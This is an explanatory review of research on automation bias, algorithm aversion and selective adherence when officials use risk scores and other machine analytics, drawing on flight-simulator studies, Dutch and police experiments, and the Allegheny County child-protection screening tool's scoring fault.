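# Automation bias and new errors when machine analytics support government decisions

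## Machine analytics in public agencies, automation bias and how errors are counted

Machine analytics is any score, forecast, data match or text that a computer produces to inform a public agency's decision. Tax authorities, benefit offices, police forces, probation services and courts use it when deciding whom to investigate, pay, detain or protect. Officials are the people who make these decisions or advise on them, including caseworkers, probation officers, police officers and judges.

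Officials show automation bias when they follow a machine's output even though other available information shows, or should show, that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which officials reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. In selective adherence, officials follow the machine more readily when its advice fits their beliefs or stereotypes. A rule that pushes officials to agree with a tool more often will tend to reduce aversion and increase automation bias, so an agency needs to know which of the two it has.

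### Tools that advise and tools that act

The simplest tool is a rule-based calculation. A benefit office enters a family's income, rent and number of children, and a program calculates the amount using the formula in the regulations. Data matching compares records that agencies collected for different purposes. For example, the British tax authority used travel data to look for child benefit recipients who had moved abroad. A statistical risk score is a probability that a model fitted to past cases calculates from facts about a person. Dutch probation officers used one such model, OxRec, to estimate the chance that an offender would reoffend. A language model generates text based on patterns in its training text. A police analyst might use one to summarise past disorder at a stadium.

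To turn a score into a decision, somebody must set a threshold, the value above which the agency flags a case or reports a match. Risk scores also need to be calibrated, meaning that predicted frequencies agree with observed ones. If a calibrated model gives a group of people a 20% risk of reoffending, about 20% of them reoffend.

Any of these tools can either advise an official or act unless someone intervenes. With an advisory tool, nothing happens until the official decides, and a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation is an override. A tool that acts sends the demand for repayment or stops the payment itself, and often the first person who can object is the one who receives the letter. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, an article on how much of a task to hand over, favours full automation for rigid tasks that need no flexibility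 and are unlikely to fail. Applying a benefit formula seems to fit that description only when a claimant's circumstances are among the cases its designers had in mind. In practice, an advisory tool has much the same effect as one that acts if officials almost never override its recommendations.

### The cockpit studies

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots and students working with computerised aids in flight simulators. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues described it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong machine advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

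The clearest measurement comes from an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for 100 events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always right. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a false instruction at six others.

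Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (about 65%), although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map. Over the whole session, however, the aided group gave more correct responses, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right at the other 88 events. People can therefore show strong automation bias and still make fewer mistakes in total with an aid than without one. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how often it is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

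Professional pilots also showed automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system gave a false message of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down based on the message alone, then stated in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

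These studies measure the bias cleanly because the participants had a gauge that was always right and took a second to read. A caseworker has no equivalent, since the file may be incomplete, the claimant's account may be untrue, and checking either can take hours. The cockpit studies show that people make both kinds of error even when conditions favour avoiding them, but their error rates cannot be used to predict the rate in a benefit office.

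### Algorithm aversion

The case for using statistical tools rests on a long record of comparisons with human forecasters. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. People often prefer the human forecast anyway, and the paper reports five studies that examine when they do.

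In one experiment by Dietvorst and his co-authors, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real past students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants had to use the model for all ten students or for none, a starker choice than most officials face.

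The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both how often people followed wrong advice from an AI decision aid and how often they rejected correct advice. The participants were 1,592 members of the American public and a sample of cadets from West Point, the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. Something in the cadets' training and experience made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but it did not seem to make them more likely to accept correct advice. The experiment tested only commission errors, so it did not measure how often either group would miss a problem that the aid failed to raise.

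### Why people follow wrong advice

One proposed cause is a mental shortcut in which checking seems like wasted effort because the aid is usually right. To test what form the shortcut takes, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. She also told them how reliable each source was. With both in plain view, the students mostly went with the more reliable source and on average showed no preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than weighing and dismissing them. If the same holds in an agency, it matters a good deal whether the evidence against a score appears beside it on the screen or in another system.

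Workload may be another cause, since people with several tasks may knowingly rely on an imperfect tool to save attention for the rest. But the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer support for pathologists, finds the earlier literature ambiguous on time pressure, whose effect may depend on the task. The students in Skitka's study found the work as hard with the aid as without it.

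A tool's past accuracy builds trust, and trust predicts how often people use it, but trust cannot fully explain why people follow wrong advice. The students in the simulator underestimated their aid, thinking that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed its false instructions. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found something similar among clinicians who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them on others, and the harmful effects could occur even when readers openly mistrusted it. The researchers suggest several ways a reader might miss a cancer. The reader may stop searching too soon, treat the absence of a mark as evidence of health, or start to require stronger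 signs before acting when there is no mark. Only some of these errors are complacency, and telling staff to be more careful will not prevent the others.

The need to justify departures may matter more in government than in a cockpit. Where an agency demands a written reason for every override and none for agreement, agreeing takes less work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had favourable attitudes to AI. Accountability can also encourage checking. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, though the accountability that the experimenters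 imposed had no significant effect.

Bengio and colleagues write that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has grown since January 2025, and that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. They also cite a study in which writing with a chatbot moved both the text and the writer's own opinions towards the views the model suggested. This is a concern for any agency whose officials draft reports with a chatbot, because the official's judgement is then no longer an independent check on the draft. Researchers still have little access to data on how people use these systems at work, and experiments on public officials have given mixed results.

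### Where an error can enter

By the time an official sees an output, several people have already had the chance to get something wrong.

- Programmers or lawyers may turn the law into code wrongly. A statute pays for a child up to the eighteenth birthday, for instance, and the program stops at the start of that month.
- The data may be bad or incomplete: an old address, a missing payslip, two people with the same name and date of birth.
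- An agency may apply a model to people it does not fit. A model fitted to salaried city workers will misjudge farmers whose income arrives once a year.
- A coding slip can spoil a sound design, as when a programmer swaps two weights or enters months where the formula expects years.
- The work process may change around the tool. If managers remove the step in which a clerk telephoned the claimant, an unchanged data match starts to produce wrong decisions that the call used to prevent.
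- Finally, the official may misread the output, for example by taking "high risk" to mean "more likely than not" when three in ten people in that category reoffend.

Where an error enters the process largely determines who could notice it. A caseworker with the file open may spot an old address, but if scoring weights have been swapped, the wrong score looks exactly like a right one. An official who follows that score shows automation bias only if other information available to them contradicts it. Otherwise the fault lies earlier in the process, and the official could not have caught it by checking more carefully.

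### Counting the errors

A tool that sounds accurate can be wrong most of the times it flags a claim, as an invented example shows. A benefit office has 100,000 claims, of which 2% contain an error. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the feature being looked for. The office's tool catches half of the claims with errors. It also wrongly flags 5% of the sound claims, which is its false positive rate.

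The tool flags 1,000 of the 2,000 wrong claims and 5% of the 98,000 sound ones, which is 4,900. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are actually wrong, is therefore 1,000 / 5,900, or 17%. An official who reads "5% false positives" as "95% of the flags are right" has mistaken a share of the sound claims for a share of the flagged ones.

In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of wrong claims that the tool catches and f the false positive rate, then

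precision = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

With h at 50% and f at 5%, the same tool gives very different results in different caseloads of 100,000:

| Base rate | Wrong claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 4,975 | 5% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 53% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 71% |

A pilot on claims that staff already suspect, where errors are common, will make the tool look far better than it will be across the whole caseload. Overall accuracy is also misleading. If 2% of claims contain errors, the tool classifies about 94.1% of all claims correctly, while a tool that flagged nothing would be correct on about 98%.

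The example also shows how many errors each form of automation bias can produce. Officials who uphold every flag make 4,900 commission errors, and those who never look at an unflagged claim miss 1,000 wrong ones. Complaints may reveal the commission errors, but the office won't discover the missed claims unless it also checks claims that the tool passed.

### How a repair can add an error

An error introduced by a fix is a mistake that would not have occurred without a change made to correct an earlier one. It differs from an older mistake that the fix only revealed. Telling them apart requires asking what would have happened if the agency had not changed the tool.

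Sometimes the repair changes a part that other parts depend on. Suppose the benefit office tries to reduce the 1,000 missed claims by lowering the threshold until the tool catches 80% of wrong claims and flags 15% of sound ones. The number of flags rises from 5,900 to 16,300, and the same staff now have just over a third of the time for each. Alberdi and colleagues write that in alerting systems generally, greater sensitivity usually brings more false prompts, which take up time and attention, so people search less effectively for what the tool did not mark. The tool misses fewer wrong claims, but staff may now approve flagged claims that they would have caught before.

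A repair can also shift the harm from errors to other people. If the office instead raises the threshold so that the tool catches 30% of wrong claims and flags only 1% of sound ones, false flags fall from 4,900 to 980, sparing 3,920 claimants a needless investigation. But missed errors rise from 1,000 to 1,400. If the additional 400 are overpayments, they cost the public money. If they are underpayments, the claimants never learn that they are owed money.

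The repair may instead add a safeguard, such as a second reader or the human review that the law often requires, which gives everyone earlier in the process a reason to check less. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew the simulator alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed no fewer events and followed no fewer false instructions than the students flying alone. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction did not help, nor did telling participants that they must verify. Only training that explained these omission and commission errors helped. It reduced the average number of false instructions followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not change the number of missed events.

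## Experiments in which officials were given machine advice

The simulator studies tested pilots and students, whose work differs a good deal from that of a public agency. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people over-rely on a score when deciding for a public body. The first two experiments tested 605 and 904 citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards without a professional qualification. The third tested 1,345 civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies.

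### A decision about three teachers

Each participant acted as a board member of an invented secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, so the participant chose one to let go. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher, which was positive for one, mixed for another and negative for the third. It also showed scores of 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 for how well the teachers would perform in future, which the instructions described as 95% accurate. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had.

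The researchers never gave the lowest score to the teacher with the negative evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. Dismissing the teacher who scored 4 counted as following the score. The experiment was based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite her good record.

Few participants followed the score, whoever had produced it:

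| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

An odds ratio of 1 means that people were equally likely to follow the algorithm and the consultants. Among the citizens, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance, but even the two citizen samples combined were too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about five percentage points. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice, and they conclude that none of the three studies shows it.

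### What the comparison with human experts can show

Earlier experiments on risk scores mostly compared people who saw a score with people who saw none. If the two groups decide differently, it may be because the advice came from an algorithm or because any number from a professional source influences people. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving everyone the same numbers and changing only the stated source. The Dutch results indicate that attributing a score to an algorithm did not make it more persuasive.

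People can rely too much on an algorithm even if they defer to human advisers just as often. Suppose that 60% of participants had followed a plainly wrong score, whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants. The two groups would not differ, yet most people in the algorithm group would have followed the machine against evidence in front of them. An agency that replaced its consultants with such an algorithm would make no more of these mistakes than before, but if it had previously used no score, all of these mistakes would be new.

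In the experiments, the low overall rates are therefore more reassuring than the lack of a difference. These rates may overstate the score's influence. Between 6% and 11% of participants in each group dismissed the third teacher, whom neither source had ranked last, so some who appeared to follow the score may have chosen carelessly.

However, the task had no right answer. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate but learned nothing about the accuracy of the written evaluation, so anyone who believed the figure had a good reason to follow the score. The experiment cannot show whether the large majority who overrode the score were exercising sound judgement or showing algorithm aversion.

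### The evidence for selective adherence

The second and third experiments also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name and others saw "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Selective adherence would lead people to let El Amrani go more often than a teacher with a typical Dutch name and the same score. The researchers analysed only participants of Dutch descent for this test.

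Among 792 citizens, 12.3% (about 47 of 383) followed the low score when the teacher was named El Amrani, compared with 8.6% (about 35 of 409) when she had a Dutch name. The difference is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks only for an effect in the direction the researchers had predicted and registered in advance. It is not significant in the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083), and it also stopped being significant when the researchers excluded participants who had misread the task.

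Almost all of the gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share following the score rose from 6.2% to 12.9% when the name was Moroccan, while in the algorithm group it rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. The difference between these two increases could be due to chance, so the study does not show that algorithms weaken the effect of stereotypes. It is also weak evidence for selective adherence to machines in particular.

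The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, following the low score in 5.0% of cases for El Amrani and 8.3% for the teacher with a Dutch name. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused families, many of them of foreign descent, of fraud. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of the civil servants mentioned the affair. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it probably made them more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants (6.9% against 8.8%), which supports the idea that the affair made civil servants more wary of algorithms. The researchers could not rule out that the civil servants, who were on a government-linked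 panel, gave the answers they thought acceptable.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which laypeople predicted whether arrested people would reoffend. Participants followed the risk score more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. These results and those of the second Dutch experiment make selective adherence plausible, but neither group of participants consisted of officials.

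### Police officers and their own judgement

Officials may also find advice persuasive because it matches what they have learned on the job. A machine-learning specialist in a justice ministry, interviewed for *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector* (2018), said that combining models with professional judgement can lead staff to use the output only when it fits their intuition.

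*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this idea on 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read descriptions of up to three crimes (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two locations for cutting off the suspects' escape. For each crime, a mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended either the location most police would favour or the other one, with or without an explanation. The researchers had identified the favoured location through interviews with other officers. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape in fast cars, so officers expect them to head for the motorway.

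Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Advice that matched professional judgement scored about 0.38 points higher than advice that did not (p = 0.003). Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, though this link was only just statistically significant. Multiplying the two estimates suggests that matching professional judgement raised the odds of following the advice by only about 10% through trust. Officers did not reject the unexpected advice outright, since their average trust in it was still between 4.7 and 5.0.

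The researchers conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports their existing beliefs. This is possible, but it was not known whether the expected or the unexpected location was right. An officer who knows how robbers escape has good reason to be wary of a system that sends the patrol elsewhere. The analysis also left out a group that received no recommendation, so the published results do not show where officers would have gone unaided.

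Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference to trust. A later experiment with retired police officers and laypeople, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), compared text, pictures and a combination of both as explanations of a predictive policing system. The combined explanations increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. An agency that adds explanations to help staff catch errors could therefore increase their trust in the system without making their decisions more accurate.

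### Identifying aircraft with and without expertise

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary's. The task had a known right answer, so the researchers could tell who relied on the machine wrongly. Participants could tell the aircraft apart by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some features hidden. After each answer, an AI system or a human analyst usually gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

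People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the AI system. Horowitz and Kahn measured background by combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

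These percentages include both changes from wrong to right and changes from right to wrong, so the fall among participants with the most AI background could mean either better judgement or more distrust. A further analysis suggests better judgement, at least for participants who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of changed answers that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70% as AI background increased. However, there were few people at the top of the range, as only 25 of more than 9,000 participants answered both questions in the AI quiz fully correctly.

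Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their first answer, so much of the switching in this experiment may have been sensible.

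*What is Human in Judgment?* used the same task to compare 236 West Point cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It set out two rival hypotheses about automation bias. One was that cadets would show more of it, because fast-moving combat encourages officers to delegate decisions and few have deep technical training in AI. The other was that cadets would show less, because West Point teaches them about military technology and its responsible use. The paper also hypothesized that cadets would show less algorithm aversion in either case.

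The results supported the second hypothesis. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of all the trials analysed, including those in which the advice was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. A separate analysis looked only at easier rounds with wrong advice, where participants could check the answer themselves. It put the rate at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. It also adjusted for practice scores, which was important because the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%.

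Algorithm aversion was about equally common in the two groups, at 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, so the third hypothesis failed. Both figures are probably too high. Counting every easier round with AI advice would give about 1,580 trials for the public (702 people × 5 rounds × 45%), almost exactly the 1,592 used, and the cadets' 516 trials fit the same calculation. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who were already right had nothing to change in those rounds, but they would count as rejecting correct advice. If so, the experiment is much better evidence about commission errors than about aversion.

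The cadets changed their answers about equally often for AI and human advice, much as the Dutch citizens had treated algorithms and consultants alike. Testing made more difference, and the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Training may explain why they made fewer commission errors than the public, but the researchers could not prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

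### Why the results differ

The experiments differ from one another, and from the simulator studies, in ways that would be expected to change the results.

| Task | Decisions per person | Evidence against the advice | Known right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' contracts | 1 | Written evaluation beside the score | No |
| Escape routes | Up to 3 | The officer's own knowledge | No |
| Aircraft | 10 | Visible features, with seconds to check them | Yes |
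| Simulated flights | 8 flights of 100 events | Gauges that participants had to remember to read | Yes |

Much of the difference is probably due to how visible the contrary evidence was. The Dutch school board members saw the evaluation and the score in one table, and most followed the evaluation, whereas Skitka's students often failed to look at the gauges in the simulator. The experiments on teachers therefore measured how people weigh conflicting evidence they have already seen, not how often they look for it.

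Repeated use matters because people learn to trust an aid that keeps being right. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who makes a single decision about a teacher has no past experience with the score and has only a sentence about its accuracy to go on. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well. Public events can reduce deference, as the childcare benefits affair seems to have done among the Dutch civil servants.

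Officials do not necessarily defer to machine advice more in real work than in vignettes, the short invented cases used in surveys. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

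The officers in that experiment also had essays, recommendation letters and school records, and the university did not use any score as a cut-off, both of which probably made the score easier to discount. The officers saw a score for every application, so the experiment could not test whether having a score at all changed their decisions. Less encouragingly, Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

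### What a vignette cannot show about a busy office

Participants in a vignette experiment read the relevant facts in a few lines, whereas a caseworker may have to search for them. The experiment with teachers did not require this search, so it cannot show how many caseworkers would give up searching when they have 40 other files waiting.

Survey participants also have no manager, so survey experiments can miss workplace pressure to follow a tool. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of eight American judges who used a pretrial risk tool, gives an example. The judges' training left the final decision to them but also pointed out that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed its recommendations. One judge took the training as a stronger instruction to follow the tool than it was. An official who fears criticism for overriding a score may follow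 it while privately thinking it wrong, and an anonymous survey removes much of that fear. Asking officials directly doesn't fully solve the problem because, as the study notes, people tend to underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them.

The tool's errors are also far more common in some experiments than they should be in a working system. About half of the recommendations in the aircraft task were wrong, whereas an office might use a tool that errs in one case out of twenty. Staff using the more accurate tool have less reason to check it and get less practice at spotting mistakes. As with the cockpit studies, an agency therefore cannot use error rates from these experiments to predict its own.

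None of these experiments measured omission errors either, because they tested how participants responded to advice about a case already in front of them.

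## Child-protection screeners in Allegheny County who were shown wrong scores

Between August 2016 and December 2017, a risk tool often showed the wrong score to staff on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores for real reports of abuse and neglect would have been unethical, so the fault provides rare evidence of how trained officials treat wrong advice in their ordinary work. It also allows a test for omission errors.

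### How the screening tool works

When someone calls the hotline about a child, a hotline worker decides whether to screen the report in, which sends a social worker to the family's home, or screen it out. The law requires an investigation if the call is about bodily injury or sexual abuse. The department may dismiss other reports, known as general protective services referrals, at its discretion (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017), these referrals sometimes stem from poverty and do not necessarily indicate abuse.

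The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives screeners a score for these discretionary referrals. The county introduced the first version in August 2016, using two statistical models fitted to its referrals from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home, and the other the chance of another call about the same child. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score across both models and all the children in the referral.

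The models used county records on everyone connected with the referral, including their age and other demographic details, use of public benefits, criminal justice history, behavioural health and past contact with child welfare services. Screeners could look up the same records and also had the caller's account. The tool did not explain its score or show the facts it was based on.

The tool flagged a referral as a "mandatory screen-in" if any child had a removal score of 18 or more, but a screener could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. The flag depended only on the removal score, so a referral could show a 20 for the risk of another call and have no flag.

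### The fault

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that scores were wrong because some of the tool's queries to the county's databases during a call returned zero where the records held another value. A family's earlier contact with child welfare services could therefore be missing from the calculation, although the screener could still find it in the records. A few other inputs differed because the facts changed later, such as when the county identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

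The researchers recomputed the score that the model should have shown for each referral and compared the screeners' decisions with both that correct score and the one shown. "Correct" here means that the model worked as designed, though its prediction about the child could still be wrong. The researchers left out referrals that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation, because screeners had no decision to make.

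The same researchers later reworked the study under a nearly identical title. In this version, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) analysed 10,946 referrals from the period after the tool's introduction. Their counts show that the score was too low in 5,836 of them (53%), too high in 2,652 (24%) and correct in 2,458 (22%). Most of the errors were small, and only 10% of cases were out by more than five points. The effect on the flag was much larger:

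| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the referrals that should have had a flag did not get one, while only 41 got one by mistake, so the fault is a far better test of omission errors than of commission errors.

### How screeners treated the wrong scores

The tool influenced screeners' decisions. Before its introduction, they screened in for investigation 65% of the referrals it would have flagged and 61% of the rest. Afterwards, those shares were 77% and 49%. The county had too few staff to investigate many more families, so the tool mainly changed which families were investigated.

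Screeners did not follow the score blindly. Among referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. If screeners had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among investigated families in this score range, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to only 15% of the others.

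When the correct score called for a flag, screeners investigated about as often whether or not the flag appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged referrals but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they followed wrong flags less readily than right ones. But if the 57% comes from roughly the 41 referrals counted in 2022, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and the difference could be due to chance.

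Fogliato and colleagues also found a hint of automation bias. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly flagged referrals as for comparable ones with a correct score and no flag (p = 0.02), and investigations of wrongly flagged referrals seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the study's strict threshold for significance (p < 0.01). Screeners could override wrong flags more often than right ones and still investigate some families only because a flag appeared. The extra work of getting a supervisor's approval to override a flag may have contributed to these investigations.

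### Why screeners may have resisted the errors

The most likely explanation is that screeners had already heard about the child from the caller and could check the family's history in the original records. A screener's job is largely to weigh the call and the records, so evidence against a wrong score was much harder to miss than the gauges in Skitka's flight simulator.

Experience probably helped too. Many of the screeners had learned to read the records before the county had a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff who started later would do as well. The researchers are also unsure whether showing screeners the model's inputs would have helped. Screeners might have noticed that a known history appeared as zero, but they might also have trusted the displayed summary and stopped checking the records.

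The study cannot show that anyone noticed the fault. A screener who gave the score little weight and investigated because the call was alarming would have made the same decision without suspecting an error. The evidence does rule out the strongest form of automation bias, in which the score alone determines the decision.

Screeners may also have made some omission errors. The fault was not random, and the researchers could partly predict its size from the details of a case. Among families with the same correct score, screeners were more likely to investigate those whose displayed score was too low, and the county was more likely to offer them services. These families were probably in more danger than their correct scores indicated, so screeners might have investigated even more of them if the tool had displayed the correct scores.

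The study has follow-up information only on families that were investigated, so it cannot be used to determine whether wrong scores led screeners to leave children in other families in danger. It also treats an investigation as justified if the family was offered services, which is a decision the agency itself makes.

### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

If screeners can correct for a fault, they may also correct for more systematic problems in a tool's advice. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that the Allegheny tool would have produced a larger gap between Black and white children if it had made the decisions alone. The county then told the researchers that they had used the wrong data and sent them a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated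 every calculation and obtained these rates:

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The original data had given a gap of 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for screeners with the tool, so the main finding still held. But that finding compares the screeners with an automatic system that the county never used. The gap hardly changed from what it was in the screeners' decisions before the tool was introduced.

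The automatic rule in this comparison would also lead to more children being investigated. Its rates match those of a rule that screens in every child the tool rates as high risk, which would cover 58% of children in the data. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding the number of investigations constant. In their data, the tool alone would have screened in 66% of referrals involving a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. The screeners' gap was 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced.

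Fogliato and colleagues found no significant racial difference in how screeners responded to scores or flags, so there was no clear sign of selective adherence. They attribute the smaller gap to the other information screeners used, rather than to a tendency to distrust high scores for Black families.

It is less clear whether the screeners' decisions were better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. With the new data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which was more accurate. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) says research on the tool showed that workers reduced racial bias by overriding "erroneous decisions", which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

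Accuracy is hard to measure here because a decision to investigate can itself lead to a child's removal, which is the outcome the tool predicts. Screeners also have aims other than predicting removals. A narrower racial gap in screening rates would be an improvement if the records exaggerated the danger to Black children, but it could leave some children unprotected if the difference in danger were real. Screening rates alone are not enough to tell which is true.

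### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies had no randomly chosen control group. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial covered 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomly assigned which households would have a score available, and children kept the same status if they were reported again.

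The Colorado tool resembled Allegheny's and came from some of the same developers. It gave a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the authorities would remove a child within two years. That chance was under 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The score was based mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and took no account of the new allegation. Teams of about five social workers heard the allegation and could then look at the score. They did not have to investigate at any score, and they were warned in training not to decide on the score alone. They recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

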